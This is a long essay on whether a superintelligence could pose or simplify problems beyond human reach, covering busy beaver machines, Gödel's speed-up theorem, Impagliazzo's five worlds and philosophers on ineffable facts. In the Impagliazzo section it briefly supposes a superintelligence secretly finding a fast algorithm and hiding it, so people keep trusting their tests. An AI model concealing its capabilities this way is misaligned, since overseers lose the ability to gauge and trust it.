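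In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) asked whether the smallest such machine has closer to 10 states or a million, and built one with 7,910. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, their machine relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman for which he has published no proof. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. The record stood at 432 states for over a year. Then, between 11 and 21 October 2026, four people in turn reduced it to 215, most of them with help from ChatGPT or Claude. The 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, comes with a computer-checked proof.

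So ZFC can no longer settle S(n) once n, the number of states, reaches some value between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this happens by 20 states. After the June 2025 records for six states, he wrote in the comments below *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his guess. Small machines can encode very hard questions. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Yijun Leng describes a machine with only 25 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

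A superintelligence would face the same kind of limit at some number of states, even if it used better axioms than ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki explains that any system of axioms that a computer can list, and that proves only true statements about whole numbers, cannot prove the values of the busy beaver numbers beyond some n. A superintelligence that was a program and never asserted a falsehood about whole numbers would amount to such a system, so it could never give the right answer if people asked it for a busy beaver number beyond that n.

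This impossibility depends on the choice of axioms. Most mathematicians are confident that the 215-state machine never halts, because they are confident that ZFC is consistent. They cannot prove from ZFC alone that the machine never halts, but if they add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, the proof takes one line.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger set of axioms can also shorten the proofs of theorems that the weaker set could already prove, sometimes by an absurd amount. Logicians call this his speed-up theorem. Consider the following sentence:

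"No proof of this sentence from ZFC has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Gödel's methods can express the sentence "This sentence has no proof in ZFC with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" as a statement about whole numbers that isn't especially long. Suppose the sentence is false. Then ZFC has a proof of it with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. But one could also prove in ZFC that this proof exists, and therefore that the sentence is false, so ZFC would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the sentence is therefore true.

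ZFC can prove the sentence, too. Only finitely many texts have fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so a proof could check that none of them proves the sentence. But because the sentence is true, any ZFC proof of it must be at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a complete proof of perhaps a few pages.

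The general theorem is that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are theorems that have a proof of some length k in the stronger system but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one. Friedman and others have found less artificial examples, including some about finite trees.

A superintelligence might give mathematicians a short proof that rests on an unfamiliar axiom. They could check every step but would still have to decide whether to believe the axiom. Asking for a proof from axioms they already accept might not help, because the shortest one might be too long to fit in the universe. Caution would be wise, because a bad axiom can shorten proofs even more than a good one. If an axiom contradicts the others, every statement has a short proof, including the false ones.

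### Setting a hard problem on purpose

These results give little help to someone who wants to set a hard problem for a particular opponent. Writing the program D requires the opponent's code. The busy beaver problems are hard for everyone, including the person who sets them, whereas a teacher usually wants a problem that is hard for the student but whose answer the teacher already knows.

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo (1995) explored when someone can pose a problem that a more able person cannot solve, using a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Gauss's schoolteacher is supposed to have told the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the boy saw almost at once that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Impagliazzo calls the teacher Professor Grouse and imagines him obsessed with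 revenge. Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss in front of the class by posing a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then presenting the answer himself. He therefore needs a problem in NP, whose answer the class can check quickly.

Whether he succeeds depends on facts about computation that nobody has established. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, all consistent with what researchers knew. Some of them differ in whether one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, nobody can find an input that produces it in a reasonable time, except in a tiny fraction of cases. Some also differ in whether public-key cryptography is possible, which lets two people agree on a secret even though an eavesdropper hears everything they say to each other.

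| World | What is true there | How Grouse gets on |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Gauss solves everything |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but hard examples are themselves hard to find | Grouse spends a week finding a problem that takes Gauss over a day |
| Pessiland | Hard examples are easy to find, but one-way functions don't exist | Grouse defeats Gauss but cannot solve the problem either |
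| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Grouse defeats Gauss and shows the class the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Grouse can also share the answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens |

In Algorithmica, Gauss can turn any quick way of checking an answer into a quick way of finding one. Grouse has to explain how the class would check the answer, and Gauss needs only that explanation to find the answer quickly.

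Gauss seems to do almost as well in Heuristica, because worst cases seldom come up in ordinary life. Impagliazzo warns that the difference could still matter when one problem leads to the next. Suppose a problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to think up, and each solution suggests a new problem. The total time needed to reach each new problem is then three times the total for the one before, so it grows by a factor of 59,049 after ten problems.

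Pessiland is, in his view, the worst of the five. Hard problems are everywhere, but nobody benefits from their difficulty. Grouse can't set a problem that he knows the answer to and Gauss can't solve. If Grouse had a recipe that turned a series of coin flips into a problem together with its answer, it would be easy to run forwards, and since Pessiland has no one-way functions, Gauss could run it backwards from the problem to a series of coin flips that produces it. Gauss could then follow the recipe with those flips and read off an answer.

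In Minicrypt the recipe works. Grouse picks a secret number x, computes y = f(x) and asks the class for any number that f turns into y. He already knows one answer because he chose x first, so he doesn't have to solve the problem himself.

Multiplying large primes is the most familiar candidate for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, and a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without looking for its factors, so it can find two such primes in seconds. Multiplying them by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. Recovering them from the product by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Mathematicians know far better methods, but no published method would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time.

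But Grouse would be rash to stake his reputation on this. Impagliazzo saw no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard. People believed it was hard because more than twenty years of intense research had not produced a fast method, but that research had greatly improved existing methods. Peter Shor had also just shown that a quantum computer could factor quickly. Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Cryptographers have since based such systems on other problems too, but no one has proved that any of these is hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ.

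If one-way functions do exist, people can set problems for a superintelligence that they could never solve themselves, and mark its answers with complete confidence. They could use such problems to test its abilities, as a teacher uses an exam with an answer key, but the answers would teach them nothing new about factoring. People looking for a new drug cannot start from the answer and work forwards to the question, so like Grouse in Pessiland, they have a hard problem without a known answer.

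Impagliazzo's story also assumes that if a fast algorithm exists, everyone in that world knows it. This assumption matters more as the gap in ability grows, because a superintelligence might discover a fast algorithm that people have missed. It could then solve in seconds the problems that people had designed to be out of its reach. If it didn't reveal this, people would go on believing that they lived in Cryptomania.

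## Whether some problems cannot be stated by human minds

A beginner can state the halting problem, and a child can follow the rule behind Antihydra. A greater mind might also face problems that no human could state. Nobody can give an example, because giving one would mean stating it. Believers in such problems therefore argue from comparisons between minds, while doubters mostly argue from how language and computation work.

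Some problems are only temporarily beyond people's ability to state, as questions about curved spacetime were in 1700. The stronger claim is that people could never state some problems, no matter how long they worked or who tried to help them.

### What it takes for a fact to be out of reach

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber calls a fact ineffable if humans can neither think it nor say it. No human could ask whether such a fact holds, so if there are ineffable facts, there are problems that humans cannot pose.

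A fact isn't ineffable just because nobody knows it. Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, gives the example of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even. Everyone understands this question, though the answer will never be known.

Hofweber also sets aside facts that are ineffable only because of their length. The earth has about 10²⁴ grains of sand, so a complete list of the distances between them would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries. The list is too long for anyone to read out, though anyone could state a single entry. Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable, meaning that people could state it if they had enough time and memory. They could not state a completely ineffable fact even with unlimited amounts of both.

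As a test, he imagines an alien that knows the fact, has mastered a human language and does its best to tell us. If we lack a word for some object beyond the visible universe, the alien can give us its name for the object. We can then talk about it, just as people talk about Socrates because earlier speakers passed on his name. A fact about that object is therefore not ineffable in the relevant sense.

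But the test would be too easy to pass if it allowed a name for an entire fact. The alien could call a fact Zorb, and any human could then say "Zorb is true". Hofweber doesn't count this as stating the fact. Someone who asked "Is Zorb true?" would not have posed a problem either, since nothing she knows determines what would count as a solution.

He thinks the most serious limits would come from the structure of thoughts. Many sentences attribute a property to an object, such as "The bolt is rusty". "The bridge fell because the bolt was rusty" links two statements, and it isn't obvious how anyone could express the same thing just by listing objects and their properties. Human languages happen to have the word "because", but some facts might need other kinds of link that human minds cannot form, and the alien could not fix that by teaching us a name.

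### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that there are probably limits to what human minds can conceive. He begins with people who never develop beyond the understanding of a nine-year-old. They can talk, count and ask questions, but they will never understand general relativity. He then imagines a world in which everybody is like that. General relativity would still be true there, although nobody could conceive of it.

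Next, he imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds. They could truthfully say that humans cannot conceive of some things about the world. Finally, he removes these beings and leaves everything else unchanged. What they would have said about us is still true, so a fact can be beyond human understanding even if no mind understands it.

Nine-year-olds are a better comparison than the animals McGinn relied on, because they have language. They can state Goldbach's conjecture once they know what a prime number is, but not the Riemann Hypothesis, which is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. A nine-year-old might also suspect that some things are beyond all nine-year-olds, and would be right even without being able to name any. If Nagel is right, adults who wonder whether some things are beyond all humans are in the same position.

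However, real nine-year-olds go on to learn more, so Nagel has to stipulate that his never do. He therefore assumes that a mind could have a language and still be permanently unable to form certain concepts, which is part of what his opponents deny. His argument also requires a level of understanding above ours. The levels below ours give some reason to expect one, but ours could be the highest.

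Nagel's main opponents tie what exists to what humans could think of, a view he regards as a form of idealism. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates it as the thesis that if something exists, someone with roughly our mental capacities could conceive that it exists. T. R. Edward quotes Nagel's demand that anyone who argues for this must show that the notion of something we could not think about "makes no sense". Donald Davidson, whom Nagel accuses of holding the view, gave an argument that comes close to meeting the demand.

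### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argues against the idea that people might organise the world through concepts so different that they could not understand each other. He assumes that people whose languages translate into each other share a set of concepts. A wholly alien set of concepts would then require a language that nobody could translate into ours.

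A quick argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity as speech is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson accepts this conclusion but admits that, without further argument, this amounts to stipulating that every language must be translatable. Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, also poses an obvious difficulty for the argument. Nobody has deciphered it, but archaeologists are confident that it is writing because its signs recur in word-like groups next to numerals. Davidson could reply that they would be able to translate it if they had more texts.

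In his fuller argument, Davidson asks what could make something a language besides our being able to translate it. One common answer is that a language organises the world or our experience of it. He objects that organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language can organise the world only by distinguishing the things in it. If we distinguish the same things, the language must be a lot like ours. Another common answer is that a language fits the facts, but he thinks this only means that its sentences are mostly true. An alien set of concepts would therefore need a language whose sentences were mostly true but untranslatable.

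Davidson then argues that we don't understand truth independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test for any theory of truth. If the theory is in English and deals with German, it must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement is a translation of the German sentence. Nobody could fill in the second half for an untranslatable sentence, so he sees little hope of saying what it would mean for such a sentence to be true.

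An interpreter would not solve the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us that she can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we know that she is translating. If she says so, we have to wonder whether we have translated her correctly.

Davidson is also sceptical about languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can work this out only because we assume that most of his other beliefs are true. Interpreters always have to make this assumption, so Davidson concludes that they could never have good grounds for saying that a speaker's concepts or beliefs were completely unlike their own. He doesn't conclude that everyone has the same concepts, because he thinks we can't make sense of that claim either if we can't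 make sense of concepts being different.

This argument is much stronger against a wholly alien language than against Nagel. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can translate only some of what we say. Superior beings might likewise be able to express all our thoughts in their language, and many others. We would share enough with them to recognise them as speakers, but we still could not translate some of their sentences. Davidson mentions in passing that he will neglect possible asymmetries between languages, but Nagel's case is such an asymmetry.

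Some concepts may also exist that we could never recognise. Nine-year-olds who followed Davidson could never judge that adults had radically different concepts, but adults would still have general relativity. Davidson would say that talk of concepts nobody could recognise has no clear meaning. Nagel can answer that we understand such talk when we apply it to the nine-year-olds.

Translation may not be necessary for understanding. Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) makes this point in reply to Davidson and to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam. If people had to translate a language before they could understand it, no child could learn a first one. Adults can also learn a second language by immersion, and may then understand expressions that have no equivalent in their first. For example, Sankey holds that "dephlogisticated air", a term from an eighteenth-century theory of burning,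 has no translation in the later oxygen theory, although chemists sometimes used it for the gas we call oxygen. Historians can still learn what it meant by learning the old theory.

Sankey's reply gives only limited support to the view that some problems are beyond human reach, because a human who can learn a language can also pose the problems its speakers pose. Nagel's view requires a language with at least some parts that people could neither translate nor learn. His example of the nine-year-olds shows that the idea of such a language is intelligible, but not that one exists.

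### Reasons to expect ineffable facts

Hofweber collects four arguments that some facts are ineffable. One, close to Chomsky's, is that human minds developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, such as things to eat and things to avoid. Very small things are already quite unlike these objects, so it would be surprising if human minds could represent everything.

Hofweber also makes Nagel's comparison using simpler creatures instead of nine-year-olds. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and a squirrel cannot represent that social media are central to marketing. He pictures minds on a ladder, each able to represent more than the one below, and sees no reason to think that humans are at the top.

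His third argument depends on counting. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, so all possible sentences could go in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every real number (every number with a finite or endless decimal expansion). For each real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. But we can't state some of these facts only because we lack a name for the number, and the alien could supply any name we asked for. Hofweber concedes later in the paper that the argument fails if we may add any names we need.

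The fourth argument is the most persuasive. What humans can represent depends on human minds, but most facts do not, so it would need explaining if we could represent every fact. It could be explained if minds created reality, but electrons existed long before people did. Without a better explanation, Hofweber says, we should expect that there are some facts we cannot represent.

### Closed like the integers

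If ineffable facts exist, it is puzzling that nobody seems to run into one. Hofweber contrasts people with an imagined creature that can only represent things whose English names begin with the letter b. This creature would constantly see things it had no concept for and come across scientific questions it could not answer.

He explains why with a comparison from arithmetic. The integers are the whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two integers always gives another integer, so mathematicians say the integers are closed under these operations. Creatures that could talk only about integers and these three operations could ask what 7 × 8 or 8 − 10 is, and they could always state the answer. They would believe that integers were the only numbers. There are infinitely many fractions between any two integers, but none of their questions would lead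 them to one. If they had the concept of division, they could ask what 1 ÷ 2 is and would need a new number to answer.

Mathematicians call a set of numbers with operations like these an algebra, and a smaller closed set inside it a sub-algebra. Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts humans can represent form a similar closed part of a larger reality, closed under relations such as causing and explaining instead of addition and multiplication. If he is right, whenever we can state a fact, we can also state its cause and its explanation. There might be many ineffable facts, but we could never reach them by repeatedly asking "why".

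The hypothesis, if true, would be good news for people dealing with a superintelligence, because a human could state any correct answer to a question such as why a crop failed or what causes a disease. The superintelligence might still have problems that no human could state, but people wouldn't need those to understand the things they had asked about. However, people might not be able to find the answer themselves or recognise it as true, and it might be too long to read.

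It would also be hard to reconcile with McGinn's view of consciousness. People can state that brains produce consciousness, so if explanations never lead out of the sub-algebra, people can state the explanation too. But Hofweber claims closure only for almost all questions, so consciousness could be an exception. Another exception is "What are all the ineffable truths?", which humans can ask but could not state the answer to.

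Answers to questions about reality as a whole are less reliable. The creatures would say yes if asked whether every number is an integer, and they would be wrong. Hofweber thinks people might be making the same mistake when they find it obvious that everything is material. They can state both possible answers but have no access to the facts that might count against the one they prefer.

His main evidence for closure is that people never notice an ineffable explanation, but they probably wouldn't notice one if it existed. If the explanation of some disease were ineffable, medical researchers would run experiments, form theories and fail, just as they do when they haven't found the answer yet. People once puzzled over the sun without noticing that they lacked the concept of fusion.

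The comparison with integers also depends on a restriction that Hofweber mentions only in a footnote. He doesn't let the creatures use variables or words like "every" and "some". With those, they could ask whether some number x satisfies 2 × x = 1. They would find that no integer does, and might wonder what would happen if something did. If they could also talk about pairs, they could represent one half as the pair (1, 2) and write rules for adding and multiplying such pairs, which is how mathematicians build the fractions out of the integers.

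People have moved beyond a closed system like this before. In the sixteenth century, the known formula for solving x³ = 15x + 4 required the square root of −121, which is not an ordinary number. The Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli calculated with it anyway and got the correct solution, 4. An ordinary fact had led him to form the concept of a new kind of number. Hofweber could say that such numbers were always within human reach, and that people stop extending their concepts only when these are more or less closed. But the example makes human minds look much less confined than his creatures.

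Hofweber ultimately rejects ineffable facts because of a theory about how people talk about facts. If his daughter wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though no unicorn exists. The word "something" generalises over the ways a speaker could complete the sentence "She wants …" rather than picking out an item from a collection. He thinks people talk about "every fact" in the same way. "Humans can express every fact" then amounts to an endless list: humans can express that grass is green, that snow is white, and so on for every sentence in the speaker's own language. Everything on the list is true, so humans can express every fact and no alien could express more.

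He compares this with a man who claims to own everything because he uses "everything" to mean only what he owns. That man restricts the word's meaning, whereas Hofweber believes he is describing how the word already works. But Nagel's nine-year-olds could give the same argument in their language and conclude that they could express every fact. Anyone who knows general relativity knows of facts those children could not express, and so has good reason to distrust the argument.

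Krasimira Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also rejects ineffable facts, arguing that the idea of a truth with a structure humans cannot represent is incoherent. She does allow that the explanation of why anything exists at all could not be put into words. On her view, people could grasp it only through an insight that doesn't involve concepts. People can state that something exists, so if she is right, they can state at least one fact whose explanation they cannot state.

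### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, calls humans universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He gave his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

He says brains are universal computers, which means that with enough time and memory they could run any program. Hardware can therefore limit a mind only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

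Some people suspect that a brain needs special hardware to understand certain concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, believes that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that a special part of a brain could affect the rest only by sending signals and changing chemical concentrations. A device that computed the same signals and changes would do the same job, so anyone born without that part could use the device.

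Deutsch attributes almost all the remaining differences between people to software, which includes their knowledge, culture and interests. Patel objected that over a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, although they might have to learn much of a new culture first, and that only something like brain damage would permanently prevent it. If he is right, Nagel's nine-year-olds either have damaged brains or could learn to understand what adults do.

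Patel also pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, and took this as a sign that hardware matters. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, which seems far-fetched. But the studies are weak evidence either way, because IQ tests mostly measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions they understand, not whether there are concepts they could never form.

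People can carry out a program by hand without understanding the result, which is a problem for the argument from universality. A patient nine-year-old could derive the results of general relativity this way. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, without understanding a word. Some critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man doesn't, and he could not pose any of the questions himself.

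Deutsch thinks it would probably be possible to transfer the program of a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. He describes this as creating a person inside deficient hardware, rather than teaching an ape, and says it would be highly immoral. By the same reasoning, installing a superintelligence's program in a human brain would create a superintelligence there without teaching the human anything.

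He could reply that people also change their software when they learn, though more gradually, and that a child who becomes a physicist is still the same person. How much this reply helps depends on who counts as "us". Nagel means beings with roughly our present mental capacities. As Edward explains, a person who improved enough to conceive of things beyond those capacities would no longer be one of us in that sense. Deutsch would still count that person as human. Nagel and Deutsch could therefore agree about what unaided people can understand, and much of their dispute would be about how much help to allow.

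Limits of time and memory may be enough to put some problems out of reach in practice. Deutsch concedes that some travelling salesman problems, like the dispatcher's, would take longer to solve than the universe has existed. Stating a problem can also take too long. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. If the shortest statement of a problem in human terms ran to a trillion words, reading it would take about 95 such lifetimes. More speed and memory would help, but until people have them, no individual could take in the whole problem. A large team could divide the text among its members, but that would not help with a problem that no human could state even in part.

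### What would count as evidence

Patel asked Deutsch what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch said that his view is philosophical and no experiment could prove it wrong. He wanted an explanation from anyone who claims that something is impossible, as mathematicians give when they prove that a statement is undecidable. Without an explanation, he said, one could just as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute ago.

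Some observations would still make Deutsch's view harder to believe. Suppose a superintelligence taught people most of what it knew but failed for decades to teach them one subject, even though its students were able and keen and had all the extra speed and memory they wanted. If other AI systems learned the subject easily, the natural conclusion would be that human minds were the problem. Deutsch could say that the students still lacked some piece of knowledge, but he would have to explain what it was and why nobody could teach it.

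Nagel's comparison of humans to permanent nine-year-olds would be much weaker if people worked with far more capable systems for a long time and eventually learned every concept those systems used. Nagel could still insist that other facts lay beyond both humans and the systems, but his comparison would no longer give much reason to believe it.

Davidson's position would face a serious problem if two AI systems exchanged messages that nobody could translate and one of them then built a working engine from the other's design. Experimenters could scramble the messages to see whether the second system could still build a working engine. If it couldn't, Davidson could reply that the messages carried information as tree rings do, without being true or false. That reply would be difficult to maintain if the systems also used the messages to point out each other's mistakes.

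The sub-algebra hypothesis is the easiest to test, because it concerns explanations of ordinary facts. A superintelligence might keep designing alloys that behaved exactly as it predicted, but never be able to explain to any metallurgist why they did. If this happened in one field after another, the facts people can state would not be closed under explanation, although the case for ineffable facts would be stronger. A single failure would be weak evidence, since the system might be a poor teacher or might withhold the explanation.

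## Whether a greater mind could put its problems in simplified form

A simplified form of a problem is a restatement that a less able mind can handle, whether or not it loses some of the content. Parents often simplify adult problems for their children. For example, they might turn a decision about a mortgage into the question of whether the family should move to a house with a garden. A superintelligence could perhaps do the same for people, even with problems that no human would ever have thought of.

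Some people think a greater mind could always put its problems in simplified form. Their argument is usually informal and has no standard version, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who can pose a problem can write it down in a general language, such as English or a programming language.
2. If the statement is too long to remember, people can store it outside their heads and work through it in parts.
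3. Whoever understands a problem can leave out detail until a less able mind can follow what remains.
4. Therefore, a mind that can pose problems beyond human reach could still pose them to people in simplified form.

Deutsch would accept premise 1, while Hofweber's ineffable facts, if any exist, would make it false. Some supporters add that nobody can name a thing that a superintelligence could do and humans never could, in the way that humans launch rockets and chimpanzees never will. This is weak support, because people can only name things they can describe.

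The conclusion is also too easy to reach if any restatement counts as a simplified form. "Something important depends on how proteins fold" is a simplified form of thousands of different problems, but nobody could use it to work on any of them. A useful simplified form must preserve enough of the original problem for a correct answer to apply to the original. The less able mind also needs some way to tell that the simplified form is faithful. How far these two requirements can be met depends on whether the greater mind translates the problem exactly, gives a smaller instance of it, leaves out detail or uses an analogy.

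### Exact translation

Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, translated the Riemann Hypothesis from a statement about a function of complex numbers into one about divisors. Take any whole number n and add up all the numbers that divide it, including 1 and n itself. For 12, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. Next, add up the fractions 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n and call the total H. The Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if the sum of the divisors is never greater than

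H + e^H · ln(H),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For 12, H is about 3.10 and the limit is about 28.32, so 12 narrowly passes. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an introduction to the subject, points out that this version needs only elementary terms. A good secondary-school pupil could state it and test it with a calculator.

The two statements are connected because the Riemann Hypothesis restricts how much the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. If there were too many primes up to some point, multiplying them together, with some of the smaller ones repeated, should produce a number whose divisors add up to slightly more than the limit.

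A proof of the inequality would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and a single number that violated the inequality would refute it. But the pupil would learn little from the inequality beyond whether the hypothesis is true. She couldn't tell from it what the original function is, why mathematicians care about that function, or that the two problems are equivalent. Lagarias named his version Problem E, for "easy" or "elementary", and then remarked that H for "hard" might be better. He says that the hard work behind the equivalence lies in earlier theorems by Guy Robin. To know that the problems are equivalent, the pupil would have to understand those theorems or trust someone who did.

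A greater mind could not always find such a short translation. Complexity theorists study a version of this question called instance compression. An instance is one particular case of a problem, such as the dispatcher's 60 addresses, and compressing it means replacing it with a shorter one with the same yes-or-no answer.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2011), in *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP*, consider the question of whether at least one formula in a long list of logical formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. They show that no polynomial-time method can always turn this question into an equivalent one whose length is polynomial in the length of the longest formula, however many formulas there are. This holds even if the shorter question can be of any kind and any difficulty, so a cleverer reader would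 not help.

The result holds unless every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate, as every "yes" answer does, at least with the help of a reference text fixed in advance for each input length. Dell (2014) calls this unlikely in *AND-compression of NP-complete problems*, which gives a simpler proof of a theorem by Andrew Drucker. The theorem extends the limit to the question of whether all the formulas are satisfiable and to methods that use randomness and sometimes make mistakes.

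*Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) describes a related limit for single formulas. A formula with n variables, in which each condition involves three of them, can have about n³ conditions. On the same assumption, no polynomial-time method can always reduce such a formula to an equivalent question of length n^2.9.

These limits don't restrict a mind that can already solve the problem. It could work out the answer, then ask people whether 2 + 2 = 4 if the answer is yes, or whether 2 + 2 = 5 if it is no. This would technically be a perfect compression, since the answers always match. But the people would learn nothing about the original problem and would have no reason to believe that the two questions were connected. The limits do apply when the greater mind can't quickly solve the problem itself, which is when it might need help.

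### A smaller instance

The dispatcher could learn what her problem involves from a version with five addresses. There are only 12 round trips, so she could compare them all and see what it means for one to be the shortest. The smaller version keeps the concepts and the rule, but its answer would barely help her find the best route through 60 addresses.

If the problem is whether a general claim is true, a single smaller instance can refute the claim, but any number of successes may leave it open. Before the Riemann Hypothesis was proved, a pupil who tested Lagarias's inequality on a calculator would have seen it hold every time, whether or not the hypothesis was true. A computer had confirmed the inequality for every number up to 5,040, and Lagarias noted that any exception would be very large.

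Small cases can even suggest the wrong problem. Suppose some points are marked on a circle and every pair is joined by a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place. One, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The doubling suggests that six points will give 32, but they give 31. People who saw only small cases of a superintelligence's problem could likewise form a clear idea of the wrong rule. To be sure that the small cases were representative, they would need to understand the general problem, and then they would no longer need the simplification.

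### Leaving out detail

Leaving out detail is the most familiar way to simplify a problem, and premise 3 relies on it. Suppose a parcel may weigh at most 10 kg, and someone wants to send three items of 3.4 kg each. Together they weigh 10.2 kg, which is over the limit. Rounded to the nearest kilogram, they weigh 3 kg each and 9 kg in total, which seems to be within it. The simplified problem has the opposite answer, although each weight was rounded correctly.

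Rounding up avoids this mistake but causes another one if the items weigh 3.3 kg.

| Weight of each item | True total | Total after rounding to the nearest kg | Total after rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 kg | 10.2 kg, too heavy | 9 kg, fits | 12 kg, too heavy |
| 3.3 kg | 9.9 kg, fits | 9 kg, fits | 12 kg, too heavy |

With either method, the two parcels turn into the same simplified problem, although one is allowed and the other isn't. No way of translating the answer back to the original parcels could be right about both. In general, the answer to a simplified problem is reliable for the original only if the simplification never merges problems that have different answers.

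A clerk who saw only the figure of 9 kg would not notice anything wrong. She could guard against the error if she knew how large it might be. Rounding to the nearest kilogram changes each weight by at most 0.5 kg, so the true total must be between 7.5 and 10.5 kg. She would then know that the rounded weights don't show whether the parcel is under 10 kg, but do show that it is under 11 kg. Scientists routinely rely on error bounds like this. However, the bound has to come from someone who knows how the problem was simplified, and for a superintelligence's problem that might be only the superintelligence.

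In some problems, every detail matters. Whether Antihydra halts depends on which of its numbers are odd, and rounding them to the nearest ten would erase that information. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram uses the term computational irreducibility for cases where the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run it step by step. He thinks such systems always contain some regularities that allow shortcuts, and that brains work by exploiting these. For example, the concept "big cats" is useful because some things are true of both lions and tigers.

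Wolfram suspects that a bigger brain could track more of these regularities at once. If so, some of a superintelligence's problems might concern patterns that can be seen only by considering more detail than a person can manage, and a version simple enough for people would leave those patterns out.

### Analogy

Teachers often explain an electric circuit by comparing it to water in pipes. The analogy preserves some relations between the parts. A wide pipe lets more water through than a narrow one at the same pressure, and a thick wire lets more current through than a thin one at the same voltage. But water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting a wire stops the current. A pupil who knew only about water would expect current to pour out of the cut wire, and she couldn't tell from the analogy alone that this was wrong.

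Wolfram says he thinks about highly abstract ideas by comparing them with more concrete ones. He describes these analogies as imperfect scaffolding that lets people take steps they otherwise could not. He can discard the scaffolding once he understands the idea itself. Someone who never understands the idea has only the analogy, so she can treat the answer it gives as a suggestion but can't rely on it. An analogy that matched the idea in every relevant respect would be a translation, and somebody would have to prove that it matched.

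### Options that fit no human concept

People may also lack the concepts that even a simplified form would need. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts would describe poorly. People would then struggle to give it sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them. Since no human could give a direct example, Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

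In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because the ants could not understand it, and many colonies collapse.

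The humans in these stories have found simplified forms of some problems, but not of the one that matters. An ant that follows directions to food has learned something useful, and an ant turned away from its nest has indirectly helped the others, but neither knows there is a disease to stop.

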